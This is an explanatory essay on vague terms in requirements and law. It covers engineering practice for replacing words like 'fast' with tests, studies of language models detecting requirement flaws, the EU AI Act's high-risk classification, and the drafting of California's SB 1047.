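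The majority agreed that it would avoid the vagueness problem but rejected it, because the words "by its nature" referred to the type of offence and the Court would not rewrite a criminal statute to save it. The Court struck down the definition by five votes to four, though neither side claimed that "substantial risk" was too vague for a jury to apply to the facts of a robbery.

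## Engineering requirements: replacing words such as "fast" and "safe" with tests

A customer and a supplier can freely redraft a requirement before they sign the contract, but after that a vague word can become expensive. Suppose a city library orders a new catalogue under a contract that says "the search shall be fast", and the finished search takes four seconds. The supplier points out that the old one took ten. The librarians reply that people are used to web searches that take less than one. Both sides are using "fast" in an ordinary way. The final payment depends on whether the search meets the contract, and they never agreed on a test.

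Such disputes come up at acceptance, when the buyer checks the finished product and decides whether to take it. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, *Systems and software engineering* (2018, confirmed in April 2025), defines a requirement as a statement of a need, with its constraints and conditions, expressed in a "very specific, precise and unambiguous manner". *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), a summary sheet from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), lists the qualities of a good requirement. "Fast" lacks two of them: all the intended readers should interpret the requirement in the same way, and somebody should be able to check the finished system against it to the satisfaction of whoever approves it.

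The full handbook, INCOSE's *Guide to Writing Requirements* (2023), gives the example of a contract that says a system "shall provide a time display". The developer delivers a screen that always shows 10:00 am and claims, however unreasonably, to have met the requirement.

Fixing a bad requirement costs more the later somebody notices it. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that a correction costs about 8 times as much during design as it would while the requirements were being written, 20 times as much at manufacturing, 100 times at integration and testing, and over 1,500 times once the system is in operation. These figures come from research published in 2004 and 2008, and a library website is unlikely to be near the top of that range. But by the time the librarians complain about the search, the supplier has chosen a database and servers, and a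 faster search may need different ones.

### The words to avoid

INCOSE warns against vague quantities such as "several" and "about", adjectives such as "adequate", "efficient" and "reasonable", and adverbs such as "usually". A separate rule covers words that imply a measurement without giving one, including "fast", "easy to use", "user-friendly" and "minimum". Another covers escape clauses such as "where possible" and "as appropriate", because they could let a supplier treat a requirement as optional. The ISO standard has a similar list. *Rapid quality assurance with Requirements Smells*, a 2016 paper, used that list to derive categories such as subjective language, loopholes, superlatives and vague pronouns. A "requirements smell" is a sign of a possible flaw.

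Engineers try to ban the word "reasonable", which courts have long used, because a designer has to know beforehand what the tester will measure. A jury, by contrast, can work out what was reasonable after the accident, with evidence about what happened.

Some of INCOSE's bad examples are underspecified or ambiguous rather than vague. One requires a flight information system to display "relevant" aircraft. The customer presumably knows which aircraft those are but hasn't said, so the writer can replace "relevant" with "within 20 kilometres of the airfield". Asking a barber for hair "over my ears" is ambiguous, because it could mean hair that covers the ears or stops above them, but one question would settle it. Jama Software's *Writing Good Requirements* gives a short fix for each word in its table. For "several", the writer should state a number or a minimum and maximum. For "reasonable",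 the writer should explain how to make the judgment, which could take weeks if the customer has never thought about it.

"Safe" usually has to be replaced with more than one test. INCOSE accepts the word in a company's top-level requirements if it is clear enough there and engineers break it down into things they can check. For drinking water, one of these is the amount of arsenic. INCOSE rejects "allowable levels" as a limit and suggests less than 10 parts per billion, the standard set by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Water that passes this test may still contain lead or bacteria, so replacing "safe" takes a long list of limits, and someone has to judge whether the list is complete.

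### A test for each requirement

Suzanne and James Robertson, the consultants behind a requirements template called Volere, attach a "fit criterion" to each requirement, a measurement that lets a tester decide whether the product satisfies it. The original sentence and the reason for it stay in the document, so later readers know what the number is for. If the library wants new members to find the catalogue easy to use, the writer asks the librarians what evidence would convince them. They might settle on a trial in which at least 18 of 20 new members reserve a book within three minutes without help.

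A single pass mark treats a catalogue that 17 people can use like one that nobody can use. The consultant Tom Gilb developed a notation called Planguage that allows several levels. Modern Analyst's *Specifying Quality Requirements With Planguage* presents it as an answer to quality requirements that are too vague for anyone to judge a product by. The writer chooses a scale, which is the thing to measure, and a "meter", which is the way to measure it, and then marks levels on the scale. For the library, the result might look like this:

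| Part | Entry for "easy to use" |
|---|---|
| Scale | Share of new members who reserve a book within three minutes without help |
| Meter | A librarian times 20 people who joined in the past week |
| Past level | 55%, with the present catalogue |
| Failure level | Below 80% |
| Goal | 90% |

The library will refuse a catalogue that scores below 80%, though it hopes for 90%. The gap is useful because a trial with 20 people is a small sample. If 90% of all new members could use the catalogue, it would still score below 18 out of 20 in about a third of such trials by chance. It would score below 16, the failure level, in only about 4%.

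### MUST, SHOULD and five sentence patterns

Scott Bradner's RFC 2119 (1997), a document for writers of internet standards, defines a few words that state how binding a requirement is. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD means that there may be good reasons to do otherwise in particular circumstances, but anyone who does so has to understand and weigh the consequences first. MAY marks something optional. The ISO standard uses "shall" for what is mandatory. According to *ReqSeek*, a 2026 paper on collecting requirements, the standard also assigns roles to "should", "may" and "will".

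These definitions settle only how strongly a requirement binds, so "The search MUST be fast" is as vague as before. SHOULD also leaves room to argue about which reasons for departing from a requirement are good enough, but it is better than "where possible" because anyone who departs from the requirement must think about it first.

*EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*, a 2009 conference paper by Mavin, Wilkinson and other engineers at Rolls-Royce, proposed five sentence patterns for writing requirements. Each pattern names the system, uses "shall" and states the response. Four of them start with a keyword that shows when the requirement applies.

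| Pattern | Keyword | Example, adapted from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Always active | none | The control system shall prevent engine overspeed. |
| Event | When | When the aircraft commands ignition, the control system shall switch it on. |
| State | While | While the aircraft is in flight, the control system shall keep fuel flow above a stated rate. |
| Unwanted behaviour | If, then | If the airspeed reading is faulty, then the control system shall use an estimate. |
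| Optional feature | Where | Where the control system has overspeed protection, it shall test the protection before departure. |

Writers can combine the keywords. Reverse thrust helps an aircraft slow down after landing but could be catastrophic in the air, so one requirement covers a command for reverse thrust on the ground, and another covers the same command in flight.

The engineers tried the patterns on a section of the European certification rules for aero engines, which repeated amendments had turned into long paragraphs that mixed requirements with guidance. A group that included the company's certification expert broke up each clause, picked out the requirements and rewrote them. When a requirement didn't fit the patterns, they reworded it or changed the patterns. They then counted eight kinds of problem in the old and new versions: ambiguity, vagueness, complexity, omission, duplication,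 wordiness, unnecessary design instructions and untestability.

The original 36 requirements became 47 because many had contained several demands. The average length fell from 36.9 words to 25.6, but the total fell only from about 1,330 words to about 1,200. Five of the problems disappeared, while ambiguity, vagueness and wordiness declined substantially. The paper shows the counts only as bars on a logarithmic chart, without figures, so the size of these declines is hard to judge.

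The patterns probably improved structure more than they reduced vagueness. One rewritten requirement reads "The Engine Control System shall not cause unacceptable thrust or power oscillations." This is much easier to follow than the original, but it still contains the word "unacceptable". Unless another document says how much oscillation is acceptable, a tester could not check it, so the claim that no untestable requirements remained seems too strong. Mavin and colleagues also define vagueness broadly, as a lack of precision, structure or detail, so tidier sentences alone would reduce their count. They concede that the sample was small, that they cannot be sure nothing was missing, and that classifying a requirement as vague is a matter of personal opinion.

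### From "the search shall be fast" to a test

To repair its requirement, the library first has to decide what to time. The supplier might want to start timing when a request reaches the server, but a reader at a branch with a slow connection starts waiting when she presses Enter. The library decides to time the whole wait, from pressing Enter until the first page of results appears.

The librarians could choose a limit by giving some readers a prototype with artificial delays and noting when they become impatient. They might find that nobody minds a one-second delay but most people are annoyed by three seconds.

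The limit should apply to the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of searches finish, because an average can hide long waits. If 90 searches out of 100 take half a second and the other ten take ten seconds each, the average is (90 × 0.5 + 10 × 10) ÷ 100 = 1.45 seconds, which sounds acceptable, but the 95th percentile is ten seconds. This limit would not catch problems in the slowest 5% of searches, so the library adds a looser limit for 99%.

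A search that is quick for one person at midnight may also be slow on a Saturday morning. The logs show a peak of 20 searches a second, and the library doubles this to allow for growth. The requirement, written with two of the EARS keywords, is now:

> While the catalogue holds 2 million records and receives 40 searches a second, it shall display the first page of results within 1 second for at least 95% of searches and within 3 seconds for at least 99%. To measure this, a test program at a branch library replays searches from last year's log for 30 minutes and times each one from submission to display.

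The test produces 40 × 60 × 30 = 72,000 searches. Up to 3,600 may take longer than one second, and up to 720 of those may take longer than three. The four-second search would clearly fail, and the supplier would have known that before building it. People can still argue about whether the limit should be 1 second or 1.1, but they now do so before the contract, when the number is easy to change.

### Software that looks for vague requirements

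A large project can have thousands of requirements, and somebody has to find the bad ones before they can be fixed. A word list will catch "fast" and "user-friendly". *Natural Language Requirements Testability Measurement Based on Requirement Smells*, a 2024 paper, used a dictionary to detect five of its nine smells, or signs of a possible flaw, but found others, including subjective language, harder to detect. It also merged loopholes and open-ended terms into one category because their definitions did not distinguish them.

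Large language models can take context into account, but they still miss problems. Shefa and colleagues tested ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the newest released in April 2026, on 13 requirements for a robotic arm on the International Space Station. Beforehand, three evaluators judged each requirement separately against INCOSE's criteria and then agreed on the answers. The best Anthropic model found a median of 47% of the problems and raised false alarms on 11% of the items that had none. About 30 of the 117 items were problems, so at these rates the model would find about 14 of them and raise about ten false alarms. The criteria covered more than wording, and the models did worst at spotting requirements that were unnecessary or incorrect. Newer models were not reliably better than older ones, so those released since April may not have solved the problem either.

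Results on ambiguity alone are mixed. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, a 2026 study of code generation, about half of the requirements that models flagged as ambiguous were in fact clear. If half the requirements in a test are ambiguous, flagging all of them would produce the same share of false alarms. In *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities*, also from 2026, the best model found 75% of the requirements that readers misinterpret because their background knowledge differs, but the test covered only two documents. Models also miss flaws in their own writing. In *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code*, also from 2026, human reviewers found smells in 24.5% of the requirements that a model had labelled free of them.

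Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, found no benefit for beginners from using a model as an assistant. They asked 34 students to look for smells in the requirements for two video games, once with ChatGPT and once without. The students scored about 8% higher without it on a measure that combines missed smells and false alarms, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The experiment took place in May 2025, with models that are now old.

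Broccia and colleagues also distinguish smells that readers would interpret differently from smells that everybody reads the same way. Only the first kind needs fixing, and a tool that flags every "may" and "not" will make it hard to find among the harmless cases. Three researchers produced the study's answer key, resolving their differences by discussion. They deliberately did not calculate a formal measure of agreement, so readers cannot tell how often they disagreed before they talked.

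### Trying out a definition on real cases

Some terms need a person's judgment even after careful drafting. If the library wants its supplier to repair "serious faults" within a day, somebody will have to decide which faults are serious. The library can test a draft definition before signing by having two reviewers independently mark 100 fault reports from the old catalogue as serious or not.

Suppose they agree on 80. This sounds better than it is, because two people who tossed coins would agree on about 50. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

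kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers each call half the reports serious, they will both say "serious" by chance in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases and both say "not serious" in another 25%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

The same 80 agreements can be a much worse result when the thing being classified is rare. Suppose each reviewer calls only 10 reports serious. Chance agreement is then 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%, and kappa is about −0.11. Since the reviewers disagree on 20 reports, they must have picked two different sets of ten with no overlap, so all 80 agreements are on reports that neither called serious.

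With a sample of 100 and 50% chance agreement, a kappa of 0.6 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.76, so a new draft that scores 0.65 may be no better than the old one. A high kappa also doesn't mean the reviewers are right, because they may all be relying on the same poor proxy.

The 20 disputed reports are more useful for redrafting than the score. In some, the reviewers may have lacked a fact they could get with a phone call. In others, it may be unclear from the definition whether a fault at one branch counts, which an added sentence can fix. The rest are probably borderline cases, and the contract should name a person to decide them. The library should then test the new draft on fresh reports with different reviewers, because the definition's eventual users won't know how each other thinks, as the first two reviewers now do.

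### When the measurement goes wrong

A supplier can meet the search requirement in ways the library would not want. Its product could search titles but not authors, or store ready-made answers to last year's queries, since the contract says the tester will replay them. The library could keep the test queries secret and add a requirement for how many relevant books the search finds, but each addition needs its own test and costs money. Keeping the original aim next to the fit criterion at least makes it easier to notice when a product satisfies one but not the other.

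Numbers can also be too strict. One of INCOSE's bad examples limits arsenic in drinking water to 1 part per trillion, which is 10,000 times stricter than the official standard and may be impossible to measure or too expensive. For a pump that must deliver 100 litres a second, INCOSE suggests asking whether the buyer would still want one that delivered slightly less. If so, the requirement should give a range, such as 100 ± 10, because a tighter tolerance makes manufacturing and testing more expensive.

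A precise requirement can also commit a project to a design too early. "Traffic lights shall be used to control traffic at the intersection" is easy to check, but INCOSE rejects it because the town needs people to cross safely and drivers not to wait too long, which may be possible in other ways. Requiring the lights to turn red when a pedestrian presses a button would rule out a system that detects pedestrians automatically. INCOSE makes an exception where the customer needs a particular solution, for example when all the vehicles in a fleet must use the same fuel.

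Mavin and colleagues think some vagueness in high-level requirements is hard to remove until engineers have made the related design decisions. If the library does not yet know how people will use its catalogue, it could leave "fast" in a small first contract for a prototype, then use what it learns to set the limits in the contract for the full system.

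## The EU AI Act: which systems count as "high-risk"

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Legislators fixed the categories and the duties, but left the European Commission, the EU's executive, to publish guidelines on applying them and standards bodies to work out the technical details. In the meantime, many companies complained that they couldn't tell whether the strictest rules would cover their products.

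National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* summarises the Act's four tiers of AI systems. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems are legal but heavily regulated. For systems such as chatbots and image generators, the main requirement is to make clear that AI is involved. Most other software faces no specific requirements.

A company does not have to estimate how dangerous its product is to decide whether it is "high-risk". In this respect the term differs from "serious potential risk", the similar-sounding phrase that American judges struggled to apply. A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or the safety component of a product, that an outside body already has to check under certain EU safety laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts. Or it can have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education,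 law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Only particular uses within each area count, such as filtering job applications.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes the list in Annex III as exhaustive. Classification depends on the intended purpose that the system's provider (the company that develops it or puts it on the market) describes in instructions, advertising and technical documents. Adding a human who approves each decision does not take a system off the list.

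The list is therefore a proxy for danger. It can include a harmless tool for sorting job applications or omit a dangerous new use. The Commission reviews the list every year and can propose changes.

Whether a system counts as high-risk matters because compliance is expensive. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage risks, check its training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that the system complies before selling it. Research for the Commission in 2021 put the cost for a company of 50 people at €216,000 to €319,000 for one product in the first year. A company may waste that money if it wrongly assumes its product is high-risk, and can be fined if it wrongly assumes the product isn't.

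### What counts as an "AI system"

Only AI systems can be high-risk under the Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI partly by a list of techniques, including machine learning, logic-based systems and statistical methods. Critics objected that this could cover almost any software, since even a spreadsheet can fit a line to data.

In the final definition, as the European Commission quotes it, an AI system is a machine-based system that has some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The definition does not list techniques. Most of the difficulty in applying it comes from the word "infers". A spam filter trained on old emails infers in this sense, but a payroll program that only applies tax rules written by people does not. Simple statistics is harder to classify, because a sales forecast may use the same mathematics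 as a basic machine-learning model.

The Commission published guidelines on the definition of an AI system in February 2025. They exclude basic data processing, simple predictions such as a forecast that uses the average of past values, and some uses of linear and logistic regression, two old statistical methods. Companies still have to assess each system individually. Banks have long used logistic regression to score borrowers, and credit scoring is on the high-risk list, so this borderline case could affect many people. Nobody seems to have measured how common such cases are. The two classification studies described below started from collections of AI products, so they would have missed most of them.

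### The study of 106 company systems

The best-known figures on unclear classifications come from appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023). appliedAI, a Munich organisation that promotes the use of AI in European industry, produced the study with Bavaria's digital ministry. Its staff tried to classify 106 systems from a public library of examples, working mainly from the Commission's draft of April 2021. They also noted where later proposals from the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, would have changed the classification.

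| Result | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited (possibly) | 1 | 1% |
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |

If every unclear case turned out to be high-risk, 58% of the systems would be high-risk, compared with the 5% to 15% the Commission had expected. The share of unclear cases varied by department. In marketing, 13 of the 14 systems were low-risk, and in human resources, nine of the ten were high-risk. In accounting and finance, seven of the ten were unclear.

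Judith Gerlach, then Bavaria's digital minister, called some of the results "alarming" in her foreword and wrote that the unclear classification raised companies' costs unnecessarily. But she supported the Act's aims and asked for changes while there was still time, so she was not claiming that every version would be unworkable.

Many of the 42 cases were unclear for reasons other than vagueness. In some, appliedAI acknowledges, the description of the system was too short, though the company that built it would have known the missing facts. In others, the draft was ambiguous. "Critical infrastructure" could have had its German meaning or a European one, and appliedAI had to choose. The Council had already proposed the European definition, and the final Act adopted it.

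The largest group, 13 cases, fell under law enforcement. Annex III covers certain systems used by the police and other authorities "or on their behalf", and the law requires banks to look for money laundering. appliedAI could not tell whether a bank that does so is acting on behalf of the authorities. It listed one bank's system for detecting financial crime as high-risk and a similar system as unclear. This is better evidence of a problem with the wording than the 40% figure, because the same team reached different results on much the same facts.

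One of the weaker examples was a recipe chatbot from the food brand Maggi. The draft covered AI that allocates tasks based on personal characteristics, and the chatbot learns people's preferences and then tells them how to peel a pineapple. But this provision is about employment, and appliedAI itself concluded later in the study that a cooking chatbot was probably not high-risk, because nobody suffers for ignoring its advice. A telephone company's system that sends each call to the most suitable employee was a more serious case, as were trackside cameras that look for damage on passing trains. The cameras are not part of the train, but damage they miss could cause an accident, so it was unclear whether they counted as a "safety component".

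The study did not measure how often people disagree. appliedAI invited officials to classify the unclear cases and see whether they agreed, which would have been the right test. It learned from discussions with EU institutions that most of these cases might turn out to be low-risk. It expected companies to assume a system was high-risk when in doubt. If so, the uncertainty could have discouraged harmless products that officials never meant to regulate.

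### The exemptions

The legislators later added four exemptions for systems on the Annex III list, in Article 6(3). appliedAI could not take them into account in 2023, as appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* notes. A provider can exempt a system that does only one of the following:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished
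- detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment that comes later.

A system cannot be exempt if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Most software that ranks job applicants therefore does not qualify for an exemption.

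The exemptions make the list less over-inclusive, but they also add vague terms, such as "narrow" and "preparatory". In September 2023 more than a hundred civil society organisations, including European Digital Rights and Access Now, asked the legislators to remove the exemptions. They argued that the original approach, under which every listed use was high-risk, was clearer, and that the exemptions would create legal uncertainty and let companies decide whether the law applied to them.

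They had a point, because the provider makes the first decision, although national authorities can check it. The draft guidelines are meant to limit the room for argument by interpreting the exemptions narrowly and giving examples. Software that sorts visa documents into fixed folders can be exempt, but it loses the exemption if it labels some of them "useful" and others "less useful". A tool can be exempt if it shows a benefits officer the relevant law, but not if it recommends a decision.

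These examples settle many cases but not all. The Act's introductory notes mention searching as a preparatory task, and most search tools put the best results first. But the European Commission thinks a system that ranks information for a decision is probably not performing a narrow procedural task. If a benefits office uses a search tool that puts the documents most relevant to a claim first, the tool probably isn't exempt as performing a narrow procedural task, but reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether it is exempt as performing a preparatory one.

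### A study of the final text

The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a larger study carried out by a related non-profit with Bavarian government funding, applied the final version of the Act to 628 German AI start-ups. A language model searched the web for each company's products and found 2,451 uses. Five models then classified each use by majority vote, and human reviewers checked the results.

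The researchers could not classify 69 of the start-ups, or 11%. Of the other 559, they put 25.4% in the high-risk category, 26.3% among those with transparency duties and 48.3% in the low-risk category. The high-risk share can't fairly be used to test the Commission's forecast of 5% to 15%, because the researchers counted each company by its riskiest use, whereas the forecast was about individual applications. The researchers also lacked guidance on the exemptions and ignored them, so the true share may be lower.

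The unclear share fell from 40% to 11%, but the two studies used different samples and methods, so the drop is weak evidence that the final text is much clearer. The newer study attributes many of its unclear cases to missing information. For example, one company sells software that analyses batteries, and whether it counts as high-risk depends on whether the software performs a safety function and what the batteries power. The researchers could not find this out from a website, but the company could presumably ask its customers.

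A classification can also depend on small details without being vague. The appliedAI Institute for Europe gives the example of shift-planning software, which may be low-risk if it uses only the expected number of customers, but can easily become high-risk if it uses the characteristics of individual employees. Someone who knows how the software works can usually tell which data it uses.

The language models applied the high-risk label too often, giving it to 49 of the 270 low-risk companies, and the reviewers corrected these errors. Two reviewers checked each result, but they could see the models' answer and settled disagreements by discussion. The study does not report how often they disagreed at first, so it does not measure the vagueness of the Act either.

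### Guidelines and standards

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk classification, with examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft on 19 May. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reported that the Commission had extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission had apparently not adopted a final version by early December.

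The draft already answers some of appliedAI's questions. If an accounting firm is legally required to detect money laundering and uses AI to do so, it is acting on its own behalf, so its system is not high-risk under the law enforcement heading. The same reasoning should apply to banks. It would settle many of the unclear cases and reverse one that appliedAI had thought was fairly clear.

Under the draft, a system also counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding a high-risk use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes that use. Providers can therefore avoid the classification by limiting what they offer and describing those limits the same way everywhere.

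Making rules clearer does not always make them less demanding. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* observes that the Commission reads the employment category broadly. Its guidelines are also not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The part on Annex III alone runs to almost 150 pages, which is a lot for a small company to read, although the Commission has put it online in a searchable form and set up a service desk for questions.

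Harmonised standards are technical documents that set out how to meet the Act's requirements, for example how to run a quality management system. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

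### The case for delay

The duties for systems on the Annex III list were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked the Commission for a two-year pause. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had already called the rules confusing because they would take effect before common standards existed. The Commission at first refused, but in November it proposed a delay in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The appliedAI Institute for Europe supported the delay to give companies time to apply the standards.

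The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The official reasons were that the standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Neither reason was that "high-risk" is too vague. A company that sells software for filtering job applications could see in 2024 that its product was on the list, but it lacked a standard describing how to comply. The telephone company with the call-routing system had a different problem, because even if every standard had been available, it might not have known whether it needed them.

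A delay gives both companies more time, but it does not change which systems are high-risk. The second company still needs an answer from the guidelines, an authority or a court. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if some standards are still missing.

Late guidance has not always delayed the Act. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot began on 2 August 2026, but Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) reports that the official guidelines on it and the other transparency duties appeared in the EU's Official Journal only on 12 November. Those duties are simpler and cheaper to meet than the ones for high-risk systems, so a company can more easily comply without guidance.

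European Digital Rights and other groups opposed the delay because it left people without the new protections for longer. Someone turned down for a job or a loan by a badly tested system has to wait another 16 months for those protections. Some systems may never have to comply, even after the new deadline, because the Act generally covers high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the duties begin. The delay gave companies more time to sell such systems, though those meant for public authorities must eventually comply.

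### How well the charge holds up

The unworkability charge depends on four premises, and the first is true of the Act. The Act defines "high-risk" by a list, but terms on that list, such as "safety component", have borderline cases, as do the exemptions.

The figures of 40% and 11% are weaker evidence of how often such cases arise than they appear, because both include cases that were unclear due to ambiguous wording or missing facts, and neither study had people classify the same systems independently. But the doubtful cases still matter, because whether a system counts as high-risk can make a difference of several hundred thousand euros to a small company.

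The critics' strongest objection was that doubtful cases might not be settled in time. The EU has a regulator, national authorities and a court to settle them, but in the spring of 2026, with companies' duties due to begin in August, there were no final guidelines on classification and some countries had not yet set up their authorities. A company with a doubtful product could not plan sensibly. This was a good argument for publishing the guidelines sooner or postponing the duties in doubtful cases, but a weaker one for postponing them for systems that were plainly on the list. For those systems, companies seeking a delay had to point to the missing standards instead.

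The charge fails on its last premise, that no repair is possible. appliedAI asked for definitions, examples and quick answers from a central office, without proposing to abandon the high-risk category. The EU has since provided some of each. These repairs have drawbacks, including long guidelines and exemptions that themselves need interpreting, but the Act can still regulate hiring software while leaving a recipe chatbot alone.

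## California's SB 1047: "reasonable care" and a computing threshold

Unlike the EU's AI Act, which classifies systems mainly by their use, California's 2024 bill SB 1047 covered only AI models that took an enormous amount of computing to train. It required their developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophes. Many critics called the bill vague, but Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed it, objected to the computing threshold, its most precise term.

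### How the wording changed

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, changed its main duty twice. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes the version of March 2024. Under that version, a developer had to consider before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model would have a hazardous capability, such as helping someone make a weapon that causes mass casualties. If it could not, it had to adopt a list of safeguards.

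A later draft from the California Legislature instead required the developer to "provide reasonable assurance." The journalist Garrison Lovely points out in *Lies and deception* that the draft explicitly stated this did not mean full or practical certainty. Opponents nevertheless described a much stricter bill than the one Wiener had written. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill, claimed that developers would have to prove their models could not possibly be used for the listed harms. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* similarly said that developers would have to "guarantee" against misuse.

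An August 2024 amendment replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer to write a safety protocol before training, test the model before release and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It prohibited the developer from releasing the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm".

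Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model's conduct, with little human oversight, that would constitute certain crimes if a person did it. "Other grave harms" of comparable severity counted too. The bill did not say how many deaths or injuries make "mass casualties".

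That gap probably mattered less than it seems, because a developer testing a model cannot forecast whether a future attack would kill 15 people or 50. The $500 million damage limit was precise but had the same problem, since a developer would have to guess at damage that a court could add up afterwards. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill, told the Senate committee that the limit would be "extremely challenging to practically assess in preliminary testing".

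"Full shutdown" was easier to fix. The bill required developers to be able to stop their models, and an early definition covered copies on any computer held by the developer or by a company that rents out computing. This alarmed people who work on open models, which anyone can download and run. The drafters had added an exception for some licensed copies, but the California Chamber of Commerce complained that it was unnecessarily hard to interpret. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) proposed a simpler definition that left out modified copies outside the developer's control. The final text limited the duty to models and copies that the developer controls. This was much clearer, but the developer did not have to be able to stop a dangerous copy once someone else had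 downloaded it. Operators of large computing clusters separately had to be able to cut off customers who used enough computing to train a covered model, but that did not help with a downloaded copy on someone's own computer.

### Two numbers in place of a comparison

The March version defined a "covered model" as one that took more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication) to train, or one that could be expected to perform about as well as such a model. The second test was meant to catch models that were just as capable but took less computing to train. But it relied on "benchmarks commonly used" to measure performance, and the Senate committee's staff asked who would decide which benchmarks those were.

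The drafters removed the comparison and added a cost threshold. To be covered by the final text, a model had to take more than 10^26 operations to train, and the computing had to cost more than $100 million. Developers could now tell quite easily whether the bill covered a model, but it no longer covered equally capable models trained with less computing.

The cost limit also made the bill's coverage shrink as computing became cheaper. Suppose 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million one year and the price halves the next. The same training run now costs $50 million, so the bill covers only models that take more than 2 × 10^26 operations. A state agency could have changed the number of operations from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the cost limit, apart from adjustments for inflation.

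Precise wording can also contain mistakes. People often adapt an existing model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on new examples. The Assembly committee's staff noted OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text). A leaked estimate put GPT-4's initial training at 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. Because fine-tuning can take so little data, there is a real danger that someone could use it to strip out a model's safeguards.

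The final text counted a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 did not qualify on that ground, although an unmodified copy did. None of these words is vague, but this looks like a drafting mistake, and a court might have found a way around it.

### What the critics objected to

The vagueness charge was strongest against the March version's requirement that developers "incorporate all covered guidance", which included industry best practices and the work of standards bodies. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody yet knew what would qualify. The Senate committee's staff described this as a claim that the language was unworkable, and partly agreed. They called the wording "arguably overly vague" and worried about how often "reasonable" appeared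 in the bill. Wiener later weakened the requirement, and under the final text developers only had to "consider" best practices and official guidance. This made compliance easier, but it also allowed a developer to read the guidance and decide not to follow it.

Other critics asked who would apply the bill's standards. The journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) asked Wiener in an interview what an unreasonable risk is and who decides. Daniel Jeffries, the head of an AI start-up, told Fortune (2024) that nobody wanted "a small unelected board implementing vague safety standards on a whim". The drafters later dropped the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, but kept a smaller board to approve changes to the threshold.

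Many objections to the bill had little to do with vague wording. In its letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill would hold back innovation and investment. The start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter that more than 140 companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* quotes its objection to liability, that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". This exaggerated the risk, but earlier versions of the bill did require developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. The drafters removed that penalty and left only civil ones.

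Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, also objected to liability, arguing that developers cannot predict every use of a model and should not have to answer for other people's misuse. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called the certification requirements "hopelessly unworkable" because, it said, developers would have to prevent every conceivable harm, including harm by third parties. A more precise definition of "reasonable" would not have resolved either objection.

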